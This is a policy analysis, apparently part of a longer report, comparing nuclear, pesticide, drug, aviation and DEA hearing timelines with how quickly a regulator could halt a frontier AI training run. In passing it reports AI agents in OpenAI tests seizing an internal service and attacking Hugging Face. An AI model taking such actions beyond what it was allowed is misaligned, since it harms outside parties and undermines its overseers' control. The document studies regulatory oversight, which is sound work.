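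The earlier incidents may also have been warnings of the later ones. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A regulator that treated all of these as one continuing danger would have had far more time to act than one that waited for evidence about a particular run.

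Counted this way, there were 61 days of warning before the September incident, from OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 to September 20. Opening a case would have taken five days and compliance three, leaving fewer than 53 days for a hearing. A short hearing could have finished in that time, but the average trade case could not have.

Such a hearing might not have produced an order that prevented the September incident. OpenAI had already shut down the model behind the July attack, so the September agent presumably ran on a different one, and evidence about the first model would not have shown that the second was dangerous. An order against hacking tests would not have covered the September incident either, because it happened in a training run. To prevent it, the regulator would have needed an order covering all frontier training in which agents could use tools, and OpenAI could have argued that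 a failure in one test did not justify stopping so much other work.

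## Nuclear reactor licences: hearings before operation begins

An AI regulator seeking an order that broad would have to justify stopping work already under way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, usually does not have to do this, because a company may not build or run a reactor until the NRC approves it. A hearing on a new reactor therefore takes place before the reactor starts operating.

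### From application to licence

After a company applies, the NRC's staff check that the application is complete enough to review and formally accept it. They then examine the safety of the design and site, and the environmental effects. Meanwhile, the NRC publishes a notice that people can ask for a hearing.

A neighbour, a state government or a campaign group can then petition to intervene. The petitioner must show that the licence could affect them and submit at least one "contention", a specific claim that the application is inadequate. A licensing board, typically three judges with legal and technical expertise, decides which contentions to admit. If the board admits a contention, it holds a hearing on it and issues an initial decision. The losing side can ask the Commission, the agency's top body, to review that decision.

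An appeal need not delay the licence. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to change the hearing rules, explains that a board's decision takes effect immediately by default, even while an appeal is pending.

Most of these hearings are less formal than the trial-type cases described earlier. The boards work mainly from written statements, and the judges themselves question the expert witnesses. The NRC's predecessor once believed that the law required formal hearings in every case, but the prevailing view now is that informal ones are enough for almost all licences. Reactor hearings have still taken a long time, so formality alone can't explain their length.

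Under the old rules, the evidentiary hearing generally began only after the staff had finished its review, so a slow review also delayed the hearing. People often blame the hearing for time that the review took. For licence renewals, Westfair Online, a local news site, reported that the NRC's rule of thumb was 18 to 24 months normally and about 30 months with a hearing. By that measure, a hearing adds six to twelve months.

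### Kemmerer: a permit for a new reactor

The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on some licences even if nobody objects. In this "mandatory" hearing, the Commission traditionally checked whether the staff had done their review properly.

TerraPower applied in March 2024 for a permit to build Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and expected its review to take 27 months. On December 1, 2025, the NRC announced that its staff had completed the safety evaluation, a month ahead of an already shortened schedule (NRC 2025). The staff submitted its main testimony, *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (King 2025), on December 18. The Commission authorised the permit in a 26-page order on March 4, 2026 (Power Magazine), and the staff issued the permit on March 9.

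The staff's review took about 18 months, and the hearing took 76 days from the testimony to the Commission's decision. The hearing came after the review, although World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* describes the 18-month review as completed "after a streamlined mandatory hearing process". The NRC had hoped to decide by the end of 2025, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The staff finished in time for that, so the hearing accounts for most of the delay.

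Seventy-six days is fast for the NRC, and no opponent presents a case against the licence in this kind of hearing. A developer opposing a halt would contest the evidence, and a contested hearing would normally take longer.

TerraPower began non-nuclear construction on the site in June 2024, 21 months before it had the permit. A developer could similarly build its data centre while waiting for permission to train a model.

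### Indian Point: eleven years to renew a licence

The reactors at the Indian Point plant in New York were already running when their owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to operate two of them for 20 years beyond the end of their licences in 2013 and 2015. New York State and two public interest organisations contested the renewal. Their contentions included the ageing of the spent fuel pools and the effects of storing nuclear waste at the site long-term.

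The staff issued their safety evaluation on August 11, 2009. The first evidentiary hearing, on ten contentions, opened on October 15, 2012 (NRC, 2012). Another, on three safety contentions, followed in November 2015. Mid-Hudson News (2017) reported in March that the board had dismissed the last three contentions and closed the case. By then Entergy planned to shut the plant by 2021, and the board was satisfied that the remaining concerns had been addressed through that date.

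The NRC announced the renewed licences on September 17, 2018, more than eleven years after the application (NRC, 2018). By then, one reactor had run for about five years past its original expiry date and the other for about three. This was legal because Entergy had applied more than five years before expiry, and an old licence stays in force until the agency decides on an application made that early.

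The hearing took up only part of that time. About 28 months passed before the safety evaluation, and another 18 between the end of the board's case and the renewal. The seven and a half years in between are harder to divide between the hearing and the staff's review, since the staff were still revising their own work. NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 2 and 3* lists a letter of November 2014 that set a schedule for a second supplement. The case is also an outlier, since it took more than four times the 30 months the NRC expected for a contested renewal.

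TerraPower wanted a quick decision because it couldn't begin nuclear construction until the NRC had finished. A long case favoured Entergy, which could keep selling electricity while its opponents waited. If training continued during a hearing on whether to halt it, an AI developer would be in Entergy's position and could win in practice by prolonging the case until the run ended. Under proposals to license AI training, the developer would have to wait for a decision before starting, as TerraPower did.

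There was a good reason to let Indian Point keep running after its licences expired. Its reactors had operated under NRC supervision for decades, and the expiry did not make them more dangerous. A model halfway through training has no such operating record, and its abilities may be growing every week.

According to Westfair Online, Entergy also volunteered, before the case ended, to carry out its programme for managing old equipment and to undergo inspections as if the NRC had already renewed the licences. An AI regulator could ask for similar precautions, such as tighter monitoring during a hearing. These would make a slow decision less harmful if they addressed the right danger.

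### Orders that take effect at once

Under section 2.202 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can order a reactor's licence holder to change or stop what it is doing. The order can take effect immediately, before legal arguments over it are resolved, if public health, safety or interest requires that or if the violation was wilful. The order must give reasons.

The licence holder can demand a full hearing after the order takes effect. It can also ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect before that hearing, on the ground that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error instead of adequate evidence. The order stays in force while the presiding officer considers this request. The company can therefore get a ruling on whether the emergency was real before the full hearing decides whether the order was right.

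A regulator with a power like this could have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests before the attack on Hugging Face began, whereas any hearing would have taken too long. Suppose OpenAI had reported the July 5 incident, in which its agents took control of an internal service, on the same day. If the regulator had issued an order on July 6 and OpenAI had taken three days to comply, the tests would have stopped on July 9, two days before the attack began.

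The regulator would still have needed adequate evidence. OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem and could have argued that the order relied on suspicion. The NRC can answer such an argument more easily because it keeps its own inspectors at operating plants and does not depend entirely on what the company reports.

### The push for faster hearings

Congress and the White House have both pressed the NRC to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave it two years to complete any hearings after accepting certain applications. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, gave it 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC acknowledged that its old hearing schedule would exceed these limits "by a significant margin" in most cases.

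The NRC proposed new hearing rules in March 2026 and published the final version on November 3. The rules apply only to cases the agency announces on or after December 3, 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls them the most significant changes to the agency's procedures since 2004.

The biggest change is that a hearing now starts as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, and runs alongside the staff's review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, as saying that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent". If he is right, a hearing will no longer add to the total time.

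The table shows the three new tracks. The day counts come from *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites the rule. The review schedules come from National Law Review and the NRC's proposal.

| Track | Typical case | Usual staff review | Time to request a hearing | Target for completing the hearing, from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an approved design | 18 months | 60 days | 262 days |
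| Focused | Licence renewal | 12 months | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Small power increase based on more precise measurement | 6 to 7 months | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Reports of this rule sometimes confuse review time with hearing time. The Vanguard USA gives the hearing limits as 18, 12 and six months, but the first two match the usual schedules for the staff's review. National Law Review reports that the NRC expects Standard and Focused cases to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months. That is longer than the targets in the table, probably because opponents can raise new contentions later in the review.

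Nobody knows yet whether the boards will meet these targets. On the fastest schedule, a case announced on December 3, 2026, would have a target date of April 29, 2027. The old schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary stage, and the average case took much longer. In its proposal, the NRC admitted that it had often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, such as the complexity of an application or a lawyer's commitments in other cases. The new rules allow boards to extend their own deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances.

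The NRC has also moved the mandatory hearing from the end of the staff's review to the beginning, as ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported in June. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the change lets members of the public give their views early without bringing a contested case and lets staff spend more time on the review.

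The watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) that the new hearing takes place before there is any review to check and produces no binding findings. The change would have removed most of the final three months at Kemmerer, but the objection is serious because a hearing held that early can't catch a mistake the staff make later.

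### Comparison with a 90-day training run

The shortest target under the new rules, 147 days, is 57 days longer than a 90-day training run. If the NRC's 147-day period had started on the first day of the run in the earlier illustration, the model would have been public for 27 days when the decision came.

That comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, because much of its schedule is meant to give outsiders time to come forward. In a Focused case, 107 of the 217 days pass before the board rules on the contentions. A halt case could skip most of this stage, since the developer would be a party from the start and the proposed order would define the dispute. But the remaining 110 days, in which the board hears the evidence and decides, are still longer than the training run.

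An Expedited case might fit within the training run. If the board took 30 days to rule on the request, at most 87 of the 147 days would remain for the hearing. But the regulator would need grounds for a case almost as soon as training began. In the illustration it had fewer than 67 days, so even the 76 days taken at Kemmerer, where there was no opponent, would have been too long.

Preparing a case also takes a lot of work. Gayed reports the NRC's estimate that an applicant will spend 3,025 hours on an average contested proceeding, down from 3,925. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need about seven and a half weeks to do that work. A frontier developer could hire more people, but the regulator would have to keep up.

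The new tracks don't cover enforcement cases, as National Law Review notes. Their deadlines apply to decisions on whether to grant permission. A dispute over an order to stop, the closest thing the NRC has to a halt, therefore has no new timetable.

A long hearing is also easier to justify for a reactor than for an AI model, because a reactor stays in one place for decades. A 262-day hearing is less than 4% of the 20 extra years that Entergy wanted, so the decision still matters when it is made, whereas a frontier model would usually have lost its lead after 262 days.

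An unfinished reactor without fuel can't melt down, whereas a model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. To get the protection that a first reactor licence gives, a government would have to hold the hearing before training, when there would be no model to test. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, but nobody can reliably predict from a training plan which dangerous skills a model will acquire.

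The Indian Point case lasted almost ten years before the plant's planned closure made the remaining dispute not worth pursuing. An AI developer could make a dispute not worth pursuing within a few months by replacing the model, and the regulator might then have to open a new case about its successor.

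## Pesticides and drugs: hearings while the product stays on sale

Pesticides and drugs also need government approval before anyone can sell them, but the most serious disputes often start years later, when new evidence suggests that an approved product does harm. The maker can usually keep selling until the hearing ends, so, like Entergy at Indian Point, it has little reason to hurry.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves pesticides in the United States by registering them for particular uses. The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, a section of the federal pesticide law, gives the agency three ways to withdraw a registration. In a cancellation, sales continue until the hearing is over. An ordinary suspension stops sales sooner, after a short hearing. An emergency suspension stops them at once, and any hearing comes afterwards.

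### Cancellation: DDT and flubendiamide

The EPA can cancel a pesticide's registration if normal use causes "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a phrase that covers harm to people. It must weigh the risks against the benefits. At least 60 days before it notifies the maker, it must normally send the Secretary of Agriculture the planned notice and an analysis of the effects on farming. It must also consult a panel of scientific advisers.

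The maker and anyone else the notice would harm have 30 days after it to ask for a hearing. If someone does, the judge can compel testimony and refer scientific questions to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which has 60 days to report. The head of the EPA has up to 90 days after the hearing to decide.

The 60 days before the notice, the 30 days for requests and the 90 days for the decision add up to 180 days, twice the length of a 90-day training run. The law sets no time limit on the hearing in between. In an order published in the Federal Register (2024), the EPA assumed that a contested cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months.

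The DDT case took about that long under an earlier version of the law. In January 1971, the EPA issued cancellation notices for the insecticide's remaining uses. The hearing opened that August and ran for seven months, with 125 witnesses and more than 9,000 pages of transcript. The two sides disputed whether DDT caused cancer, how badly it harmed birds and fish, and whether farmers had good alternatives.

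In April 1972 the hearing examiner recommended keeping DDT's essential uses. William Ruckelshaus, the Administrator, rejected that advice in June, 17 months after the notices, and banned almost all remaining uses from the end of the year. Farmers could keep spraying for those six months. Ruckelshaus could have suspended DDT while the case continued, but he had declined to do so in March 1971.

The EPA cancelled flubendiamide, an insecticide made by Bayer and Nichino, much faster. When the companies registered it in 2008, they accepted an unusual condition that they would cancel it voluntarily if the EPA found that it caused unreasonable adverse effects (Agri-Pulse, *EPA appeals board upholds cancellation of Bayer's Belt*, 2016). The EPA made that finding on January 29, 2016, but the companies refused to cancel.

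The EPA issued a formal notice in early March, and a judge ruled for the agency on June 1. The appeals board heard oral argument on June 22 and received the last briefs on July 1, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *EAB Upholds EPA Cancellation of Flubendiamide Registrations* (Campbell and Burchi, 2016) reports that the board upheld the cancellation on July 29, just under five months after the notice, and agreed that the companies had no right to the full cancellation process.

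The flubendiamide hearing went quickly because the judge had little to decide. When a registration is conditional, the hearing can cover only whether the company met the condition in time and what happens to existing stocks. The judge did not have to settle how much harm flubendiamide did, which could have taken as long as the dispute over DDT.

The law also requires a decision within 75 days of a hearing request. The companies had 30 days from the notice to make that request, so the 75 days ran out by about mid-June. The judge met the deadline, but the appeal lasted well beyond it.

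An AI law could use conditions in the same way. A developer could agree before training to stop if a named test gave a certain result. The hearing would then decide whether the test gave that result, which is much easier than deciding whether the model is dangerous. But someone has to choose the test in advance, and a model may acquire a dangerous skill that nobody thought to test for.

Some flubendiamide stayed on sale even after the cancellation. Bayer's *Appeals Board Allows Growers to Use Existing Stocks of Belt* (2016) explains that the board overruled the EPA on existing stocks, so distributors and retailers could sell what they had and growers could use it. Downloaded copies of a model with published weights would likewise stay in use after a halt.

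### Ordinary suspension: a prior hearing with deadlines

The EPA can suspend a registration to prevent an "imminent hazard" during the time a cancellation would take. Under the eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, the ordinary suspension procedure applies to hazards that are not emergencies. The agency must first notify the maker and set out its findings, and by then it must also have started a cancellation case.

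The maker has five days to ask for a hearing, which must begin within five days of the request unless both sides agree to wait. After the evidence closes, the presiding officer, who does not have to be an administrative law judge, has ten days to recommend a decision, and the Administrator has seven days to make it. The Justice Department has pointed out that only the registered makers, not the farmers who depend on the product, can delay a suspension by requesting a hearing.

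These deadlines add up to 27 days, but the law sets no limit on how long the parties may spend presenting evidence. The EPA assumes a suspension hearing takes about four months in all, so presenting evidence would take roughly three months.

The case of aldrin and dieldrin, two related insecticides, was quicker. The EPA gave notice on August 2, 1974, that it intended to suspend them because of evidence that they caused cancer. After a hearing, a judge recommended suspension on September 20, and the Administrator ordered it on October 1, 60 days after the notice.

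Sixty days would have been just short enough in the earlier illustration, where the regulator had fewer than 67 days for the hearing and the decision. But much of the EPA's evidence was ready, because it had begun cancellation proceedings against both insecticides in 1971 and the cancellation hearing had been running for about a year when the suspension case began. An AI regulator facing a new model would have to collect its evidence from scratch.

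A second case, over chlordane and heptachlor, took more than twice as long as the aldrin case, although the EPA had already begun to cancel the products in both. The agency gave notice on July 29, 1975, that it would suspend most uses of the two chemicals. The judge recommended against it because he was not convinced that they caused cancer in laboratory animals. The Administrator overruled him on December 24, 148 days after the notice. The deadlines were the same as in the aldrin case, so they can't explain the difference.

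### Emergency suspension and Dacthal

In an emergency, the EPA can issue the suspension before it notifies the maker. The maker can then demand the same expedited hearing, but the product stays off the market until the hearing ends. The order is provisional and expires unless the EPA issues a notice of cancellation within 90 days.

The maker can also go straight to a federal district court, though the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court considers only whether the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or procedurally improper. This test is lenient enough that when Dow challenged the emergency suspension of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T in *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), the judge let the order stand even though he would not have issued it himself on that evidence.

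Courts apply a version of the warning-time test to both kinds of suspension. A hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two that a cancellation takes, and it is an emergency if that harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing takes. A slower hearing therefore makes it easier to justify acting without one.

Under this test, an AI regulator could show urgency fairly easily, since a model could go from training to release in four months. The regulator would still have to show that serious harm was likely. The court in *Dow* told the EPA to consider the seriousness, immediacy and probability of the harm, the benefits of continued use, and the quality of its own information. A disputed test result might not be enough to show that harm was probable, even if little time was left.

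The EPA used the emergency power on August 6, 2024, against Dacthal, a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli and onions. The agency was mainly concerned that exposure during pregnancy could disturb the fetus's thyroid hormones and impair the child's brain development. EPA (2024) called this the first action of its type in almost 40 years.

Before Dacthal, the EPA had last used this power almost 38 years earlier, against the weedkiller dinoseb in October 1986. SEJ's *EPA Issues Emergency Ban Of Weedkiller Dacthal, Citing Risks To Unborn* reproduces a news report that wrongly gives the previous case as ethylene dibromide in 1983.

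The EPA had suspected a thyroid problem for much longer than the emergency lasted. The table shows the steps from the first signs to the ban.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1999 | An EPA review points to likely thyroid effects in rats |
| 2013 | The EPA demands more than 20 studies from AMVAC, the only maker |
| January 2016 | The thyroid study is due |
| April 2022 | The EPA moves to suspend the product over the missing data |
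| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the thyroid study |
| May 2023 | The EPA publishes its assessment of the risks |
| August 2023 | The EPA suspends the product over other missing data, after a hearing |
| November 2023 | The EPA lifts that suspension once AMVAC has supplied enough data |
| March 2024 | The EPA warns AMVAC that it may seek an emergency suspension |
| August 6, 2024 | The EPA issues the emergency order |
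| October 22, 2024 | The EPA announces the final cancellation |

The EPA waited about nine years for the thyroid study, which arrived more than six and a half years late. In the study, fetal rats had hormone changes at a tenth of the dose that left their mothers unharmed. The EPA estimated that some pregnant workers handling Dacthal could be exposed to four to 20 times the level it considered safe for the fetus. Workers could lawfully keep using the product while the EPA waited for the study.

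Even a narrow issue can take a long time to resolve. The hearing over the missing data concerned the seemingly simple question of whether AMVAC had handed over the studies, and the pesticide law sets a 75-day limit for such hearings too. Sixteen months still passed between the EPA's notice and the suspension.

In April 2024, AMVAC told the EPA that it had suspended sales of its last Dacthal weedkiller until the agency approved new labels. The EPA replied in its order that it could not check or enforce this promise, and that AMVAC could resume sales at any time. Farmers could also still legally use the stocks they had. OpenAI's pauses had the same weakness as AMVAC's promise, since the company resumed training 22 days before it told the public.

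The order ended all use of Dacthal, including stocks that farmers had already bought. EPA reports that AMVAC then wrote that it would cancel its remaining US registrations. By August 29, the agency was already asking for public comments on the planned cancellation. The Oregon Department of Agriculture's *EPA Cancels All Registrations of Pesticides Containing Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate (DCPA)* (2024) dates the final cancellation to October 22, 77 days after the emergency order.

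A contested cancellation could have taken several years. The emergency order probably prevented that by removing any gain from delay, although AMVAC had already stopped its own sales and so had less to defend than most companies would.

### Drugs: Makena and Avastin

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give a drug accelerated approval, which lets patients have it early based on preliminary evidence. The company must run a further trial to confirm that the drug helps. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Until the end of 2022, the law called for "expedited procedures" for withdrawal that included an informal hearing.

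Makena shows how long an expedited procedure could take. The FDA approved this injection in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, and the company announced the result in March 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on October 5, 2020, and the company asked for a hearing.

In August 2021, the FDA agreed to the hearing, which it held on October 17 to 19, 2022. The hearing panel's advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA's leaders ordered the withdrawal on April 6, 2023, 30 months after the proposal.

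The hearing took three of those 913 days. Most of the rest went to deciding whether to hold it, exchanging written arguments and preparing. Covis, which by then owned the drug, argued that Makena might still help women at the highest risk and should stay available while researchers studied this. In March 2023, five months after the vote, Covis offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily but wanted time to wind down sales.

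The FDA moved faster against Avastin, which it had approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008. Later trials found much smaller benefits than the first trial had, and no evidence that patients lived longer. On December 16, 2010, the agency proposed to withdraw the breast-cancer approval. The maker, Genentech, asked to keep the approval during another trial. The hearing took two days in June 2011, and the Commissioner withdrew the approval on November 18, eleven months after the proposal.

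Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. A halt limited to one use of an AI model would leave a similar gap. For example, a developer could stop offering a model for biology research, but customers could still ask a general-purpose version the same questions.

Both companies asked for one more trial while the drug remained available. This request is reasonable when a drug might help some patients, but it also helps the company keep selling the drug. An AI developer could likewise ask for more tests while training continued, and a 90-day run might finish before the results came in.

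In December 2022, Congress changed the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. Instead of the old hearing, the company can meet the FDA's Commissioner or a deputy and appeal in writing to an official who did not take part in the proposal to withdraw approval. The FDA must take public comments, and it must consult an advisory committee if the company asks and no committee has yet considered the question. Congress also let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug.

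The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. The case lasted about seven months, from July 2023 to February 2024, which is more than twice the length of a 90-day training run. It was much faster than the Makena case, but Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and had little to gain by prolonging the case. One case is also too few to tell how well the new procedure works.

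### Phenformin and the imminent-hazard power

Drug law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if the secretary finds an imminent hazard to public health, and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary can't delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

Joseph Califano used the power in July 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a build-up of acid in the blood. About half of the patients who developed this condition died. This is generally regarded as the only time a secretary has used the power against a human drug.

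Califano gave doctors about 90 days to move their patients to other treatments, so the drug left general sale only in October. The FDA's ordinary withdrawal case, which had begun in May, ended in November 1978. The emergency power therefore saved more than a year, but it still took about as long as a training run to take effect.

The delay protected patients who would have been in danger if their treatment had stopped overnight. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it halted a model that hospitals or power companies already relied on. Few people outside the company depend on a model that is still in training, so a halt on training could take effect sooner.

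### Why some cases took longer than others

The table compares the cases in which the company could be heard before the product lost its approval.

| Case | Procedure | From notice or proposal to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrin and dieldrin, 1974 | Suspension | 60 days |
| Flubendiamide, 2016 | Cancellation for breaking a condition | About 5 months |
| Chlordane and heptachlor, 1975 | Suspension | 148 days |
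| Pepaxto, 2023–24 | Meeting and written appeal | About 7 months |
| Avastin for breast cancer, 2010–11 | Informal hearing | 11 months |
| DDT, 1971–72 | Full cancellation | 17 months |
| Makena, 2020–23 | Informal hearing | 30 months |

These are the best-known cases, not a random sample, so their average length would mean little. But whether a hearing is classed as informal or trial-type is a poor guide to how long it takes. The informal hearing on Makena took much longer than the trial-type hearing on DDT, which had 125 witnesses.

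The number of disputed facts matters more. The flubendiamide judge had to interpret an agreement, while the DDT examiner had to assess a whole scientific literature. A case about an agent's break-in would probably be closer to the flubendiamide case, and one about what a test score means would be closer to the DDT case.

Regulators can also lose time when they depend on companies for data. AMVAC had to produce the Dacthal study itself, and the FDA waited eight years for the result of Makena's confirmatory trial. These delays came before any hearing and were longer than most of the hearings. An AI developer holds the model, the logs and most of the test results, so if a regulator has no right to demand them, the whole training run could finish before it gets the evidence.

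A deadline helps if missing it has a consequence. When an emergency suspension expires after 90 days without a cancellation notice, the EPA loses its order, so it has a strong reason to act. When a hearing overruns the 75-day limit, there is no similar consequence, and the product stays on sale, which benefits the seller.

The maker's gain from delay may be the most important factor. Suppose a product earns its maker $10 million a month and contesting a withdrawal costs $1 million a month. Over a case as long as Makena's, the maker would gain $270 million by contesting the withdrawal, even if it were certain to lose. It might still give in to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

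This incentive to prolong the hearing would be stronger for an AI developer, because a leading model usually loses its lead within weeks. An emergency halt reverses the incentive, since every week of the hearing then costs the developer money, but it also gives the regulator less reason to hurry.

### Why agencies seldom use emergency powers

Emergency powers let officials halt sales before a hearing, but officials have rarely used them. The EPA went almost 38 years without using its power, and health secretaries appear to have used theirs once.

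The powers may be useful even though agencies rarely use them. Drug companies often withdraw dangerous products when the FDA asks, partly because they know what it could do if they refused. AMVAC gave up its registrations soon after the order, and other companies may have given up theirs before an order was necessary, though nobody can count how often the threat alone was enough.

But the powers are poorly suited to some cases. The main objection to Makena was that it didn't work, and an ineffective drug is rarely an imminent hazard. The same problem would arise in many AI disputes, because a test may show that a model has a dangerous skill without showing that anyone is about to use it.

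An emergency order also imposes large costs immediately. The EPA estimated that growers of crops such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of gross revenue without Dacthal. The agency studied these losses before acting because a court would expect at least a rough comparison of risks and benefits. Halting a frontier training run could cost one company far more, and officials would have to explain that decision in court within days.

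The EPA may spend as long preparing an emergency order as it would have spent on a hearing. It warned AMVAC on March 27, 2024, that it might seek an emergency suspension, and issued the order 132 days later. It expected a hearing before suspension to take about four months. The EPA spent some of the 132 days considering AMVAC's proposals for safer use, so the company in effect got an informal hearing while farmers could keep using the product.

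An AI regulator could prepare faster than the EPA did if it already had the evidence and a clear standard for acting. If it took as long, a 90-day training run that began on the day of the warning would finish six weeks before the emergency order.

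## Pilot certificates and controlled-drug registrations: hearings after an emergency order

Two other US agencies can act before holding a hearing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can take away a pilot's certificate at once, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can immediately stop a doctor, pharmacy or wholesaler from handling controlled drugs such as opioids. An FAA case must end within 60 days of the appeal, while DEA cases have taken more than a year on average.

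### The FAA's 60-day timetable

Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA must normally tell a certificate holder the charges and hear the answer before it acts. If it then revokes the certificate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and keep flying until the case is over. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the prior hearing and make the order effective immediately. A delay in the appeal then keeps the pilot from flying, instead of exposing the public to a pilot who may be unsafe.

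Until 2000, the FAA only had to advise the Board that an emergency existed, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2009). Congress then gave the Board the power to review whether one did. The table shows the timeline for a pilot who challenges the emergency finding as late as the rules allow, using the deadlines in the U.S. Code (2020) and eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*.

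| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot challenges the emergency finding, which also counts as an appeal | 2 days | 2 |
| FAA replies | 2 days | 4 |
| Judge rules on the emergency | 5 days from the challenge | 7 |
| FAA files its complaint | 3 days | 10 |
| Pilot answers | 5 days | 15 |
| Hearing, with an oral decision at the end | 30 days from the appeal | 32 |
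| Losing side appeals to the full Board | 2 days | 34 |
| Losing side files its brief | 5 days | 39 |
| Winning side replies | 7 days | 46 |
| Board makes its final decision | 60 days from the appeal | 62 |

Weekends and holidays don't count in the first three periods, so those dates can fall a few days later. A pilot who doesn't challenge the emergency has ten days to appeal, and the case can then last up to 70 days from the order.

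The judge rules on the emergency on written filings alone, and neither side can appeal the ruling. The judge assumes that the FAA's allegations are true and decides whether letting the pilot fly during the appeal would probably endanger aviation. Both sides can also submit evidence on whether the emergency is real. This works well when they disagree about urgency. But an AI developer would often dispute the facts, for example by arguing that a test was badly designed, and under this procedure would have to wait for the full hearing to make most of that case.

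A pilot who needs more time to prepare can usually waive the fast timetable. If the judge has lifted the order and the pilot is flying again, the FAA must also consent. Whichever side is harmed by delay can therefore insist on the deadlines.

Such a timetable could work for AI. Suppose again that on Monday, July 6, the day after OpenAI's agents took control of an internal service, a regulator had ordered the company to stop its hacking tests. OpenAI could have challenged the emergency finding until July 8, and the ruling would have been due by July 15. The halt would have been in force throughout the attack of July 11 to 13.

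The judge would have had a difficult decision, because nobody would have known if the halt had prevented the attack, and it could have looked just like a false alarm.

The full hearing would have been due by August 7. Thirty days is short for a dispute like this. A pilot's case may concern a single flight, but METR and Redwood needed four weeks for their more limited investigation of the July attack.

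### The DEA's much longer cases

Anyone who makes, sells or prescribes controlled drugs in the United States needs a DEA registration. When the DEA believes a holder has broken the rules, it usually issues an order to show cause, and the holder can keep using the registration until the final decision. If the agency finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend the registration immediately under 21 U.S.C. § 824(d).

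The holder has 30 days to ask for a hearing. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, and the head of the DEA makes the final one. The regulations require only that both act "as soon as practicable".

In February 2006, a federal court found that the DEA had violated a pharmacy's right to due process by not giving it a timely hearing, and lifted the suspension. That October, the agency set itself a goal of 180 days from suspension to final decision, not counting postponements that the holder requested. The table compares this goal with the averages for suspension cases in which a judge recommended a decision, taken from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Drug Enforcement Administration’s Adjudication of Registrant Actions* (2014).

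| Stage | Goal (days) | Average in 2008 (days) | Average in 2012 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension to the end of the judge's work | 150 | 416 | 274 |
| Administrator's decision | 30 | 231 | 185 |
| Total | 180 | 647 | 459 |

Suspension cases were supposed to get priority, but on average they took longer than cases in which the holder could continue operating. Those other cases took an average of 616 days in 2008 and 371 in 2012.

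Holders caused some of the delay by asking for at least one postponement in 28 of the 41 suspension cases. In one case that lasted more than four years, the judge granted 19 extensions. Although a suspended business loses money every day, some holders may have needed time to prepare or may have been waiting for a criminal case to finish.

The agency was slow even when it had almost nothing to decide. In 13 of the cases, the DEA's own precedents required it to revoke the registration, typically because a doctor had lost the state licence to practise. The judges took an average of 90 days on these cases, and the Administrator took another 203. The judges also worked at very different speeds. One averaged 43 days from the hearing to the recommended decision, and another averaged 302.

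The DEA set its goal when it was issuing five or six suspensions a year. By 2012 it was issuing 41 a year and had three judges. An AI regulator would probably handle very few cases, so it could avoid this kind of backlog if it had a judge and technical staff ready. It would still need a deadline for the official who makes the final decision, because that stage alone took the DEA longer than its goal for the whole case.

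Individual cases can last much longer than the average. DEA's *Keith Ky Ly, D.O.; Decision and Order* (2015) came out 846 days after the agency suspended the doctor. According to DEA's *Turning Tide, Inc. Decision and Order; Procedural History* (2016), the agency suspended a drug treatment business in Maine on August 17, 2010, and published its final decision almost six years later, on July 21, 2016. The registration had been due to expire within four months of the suspension.

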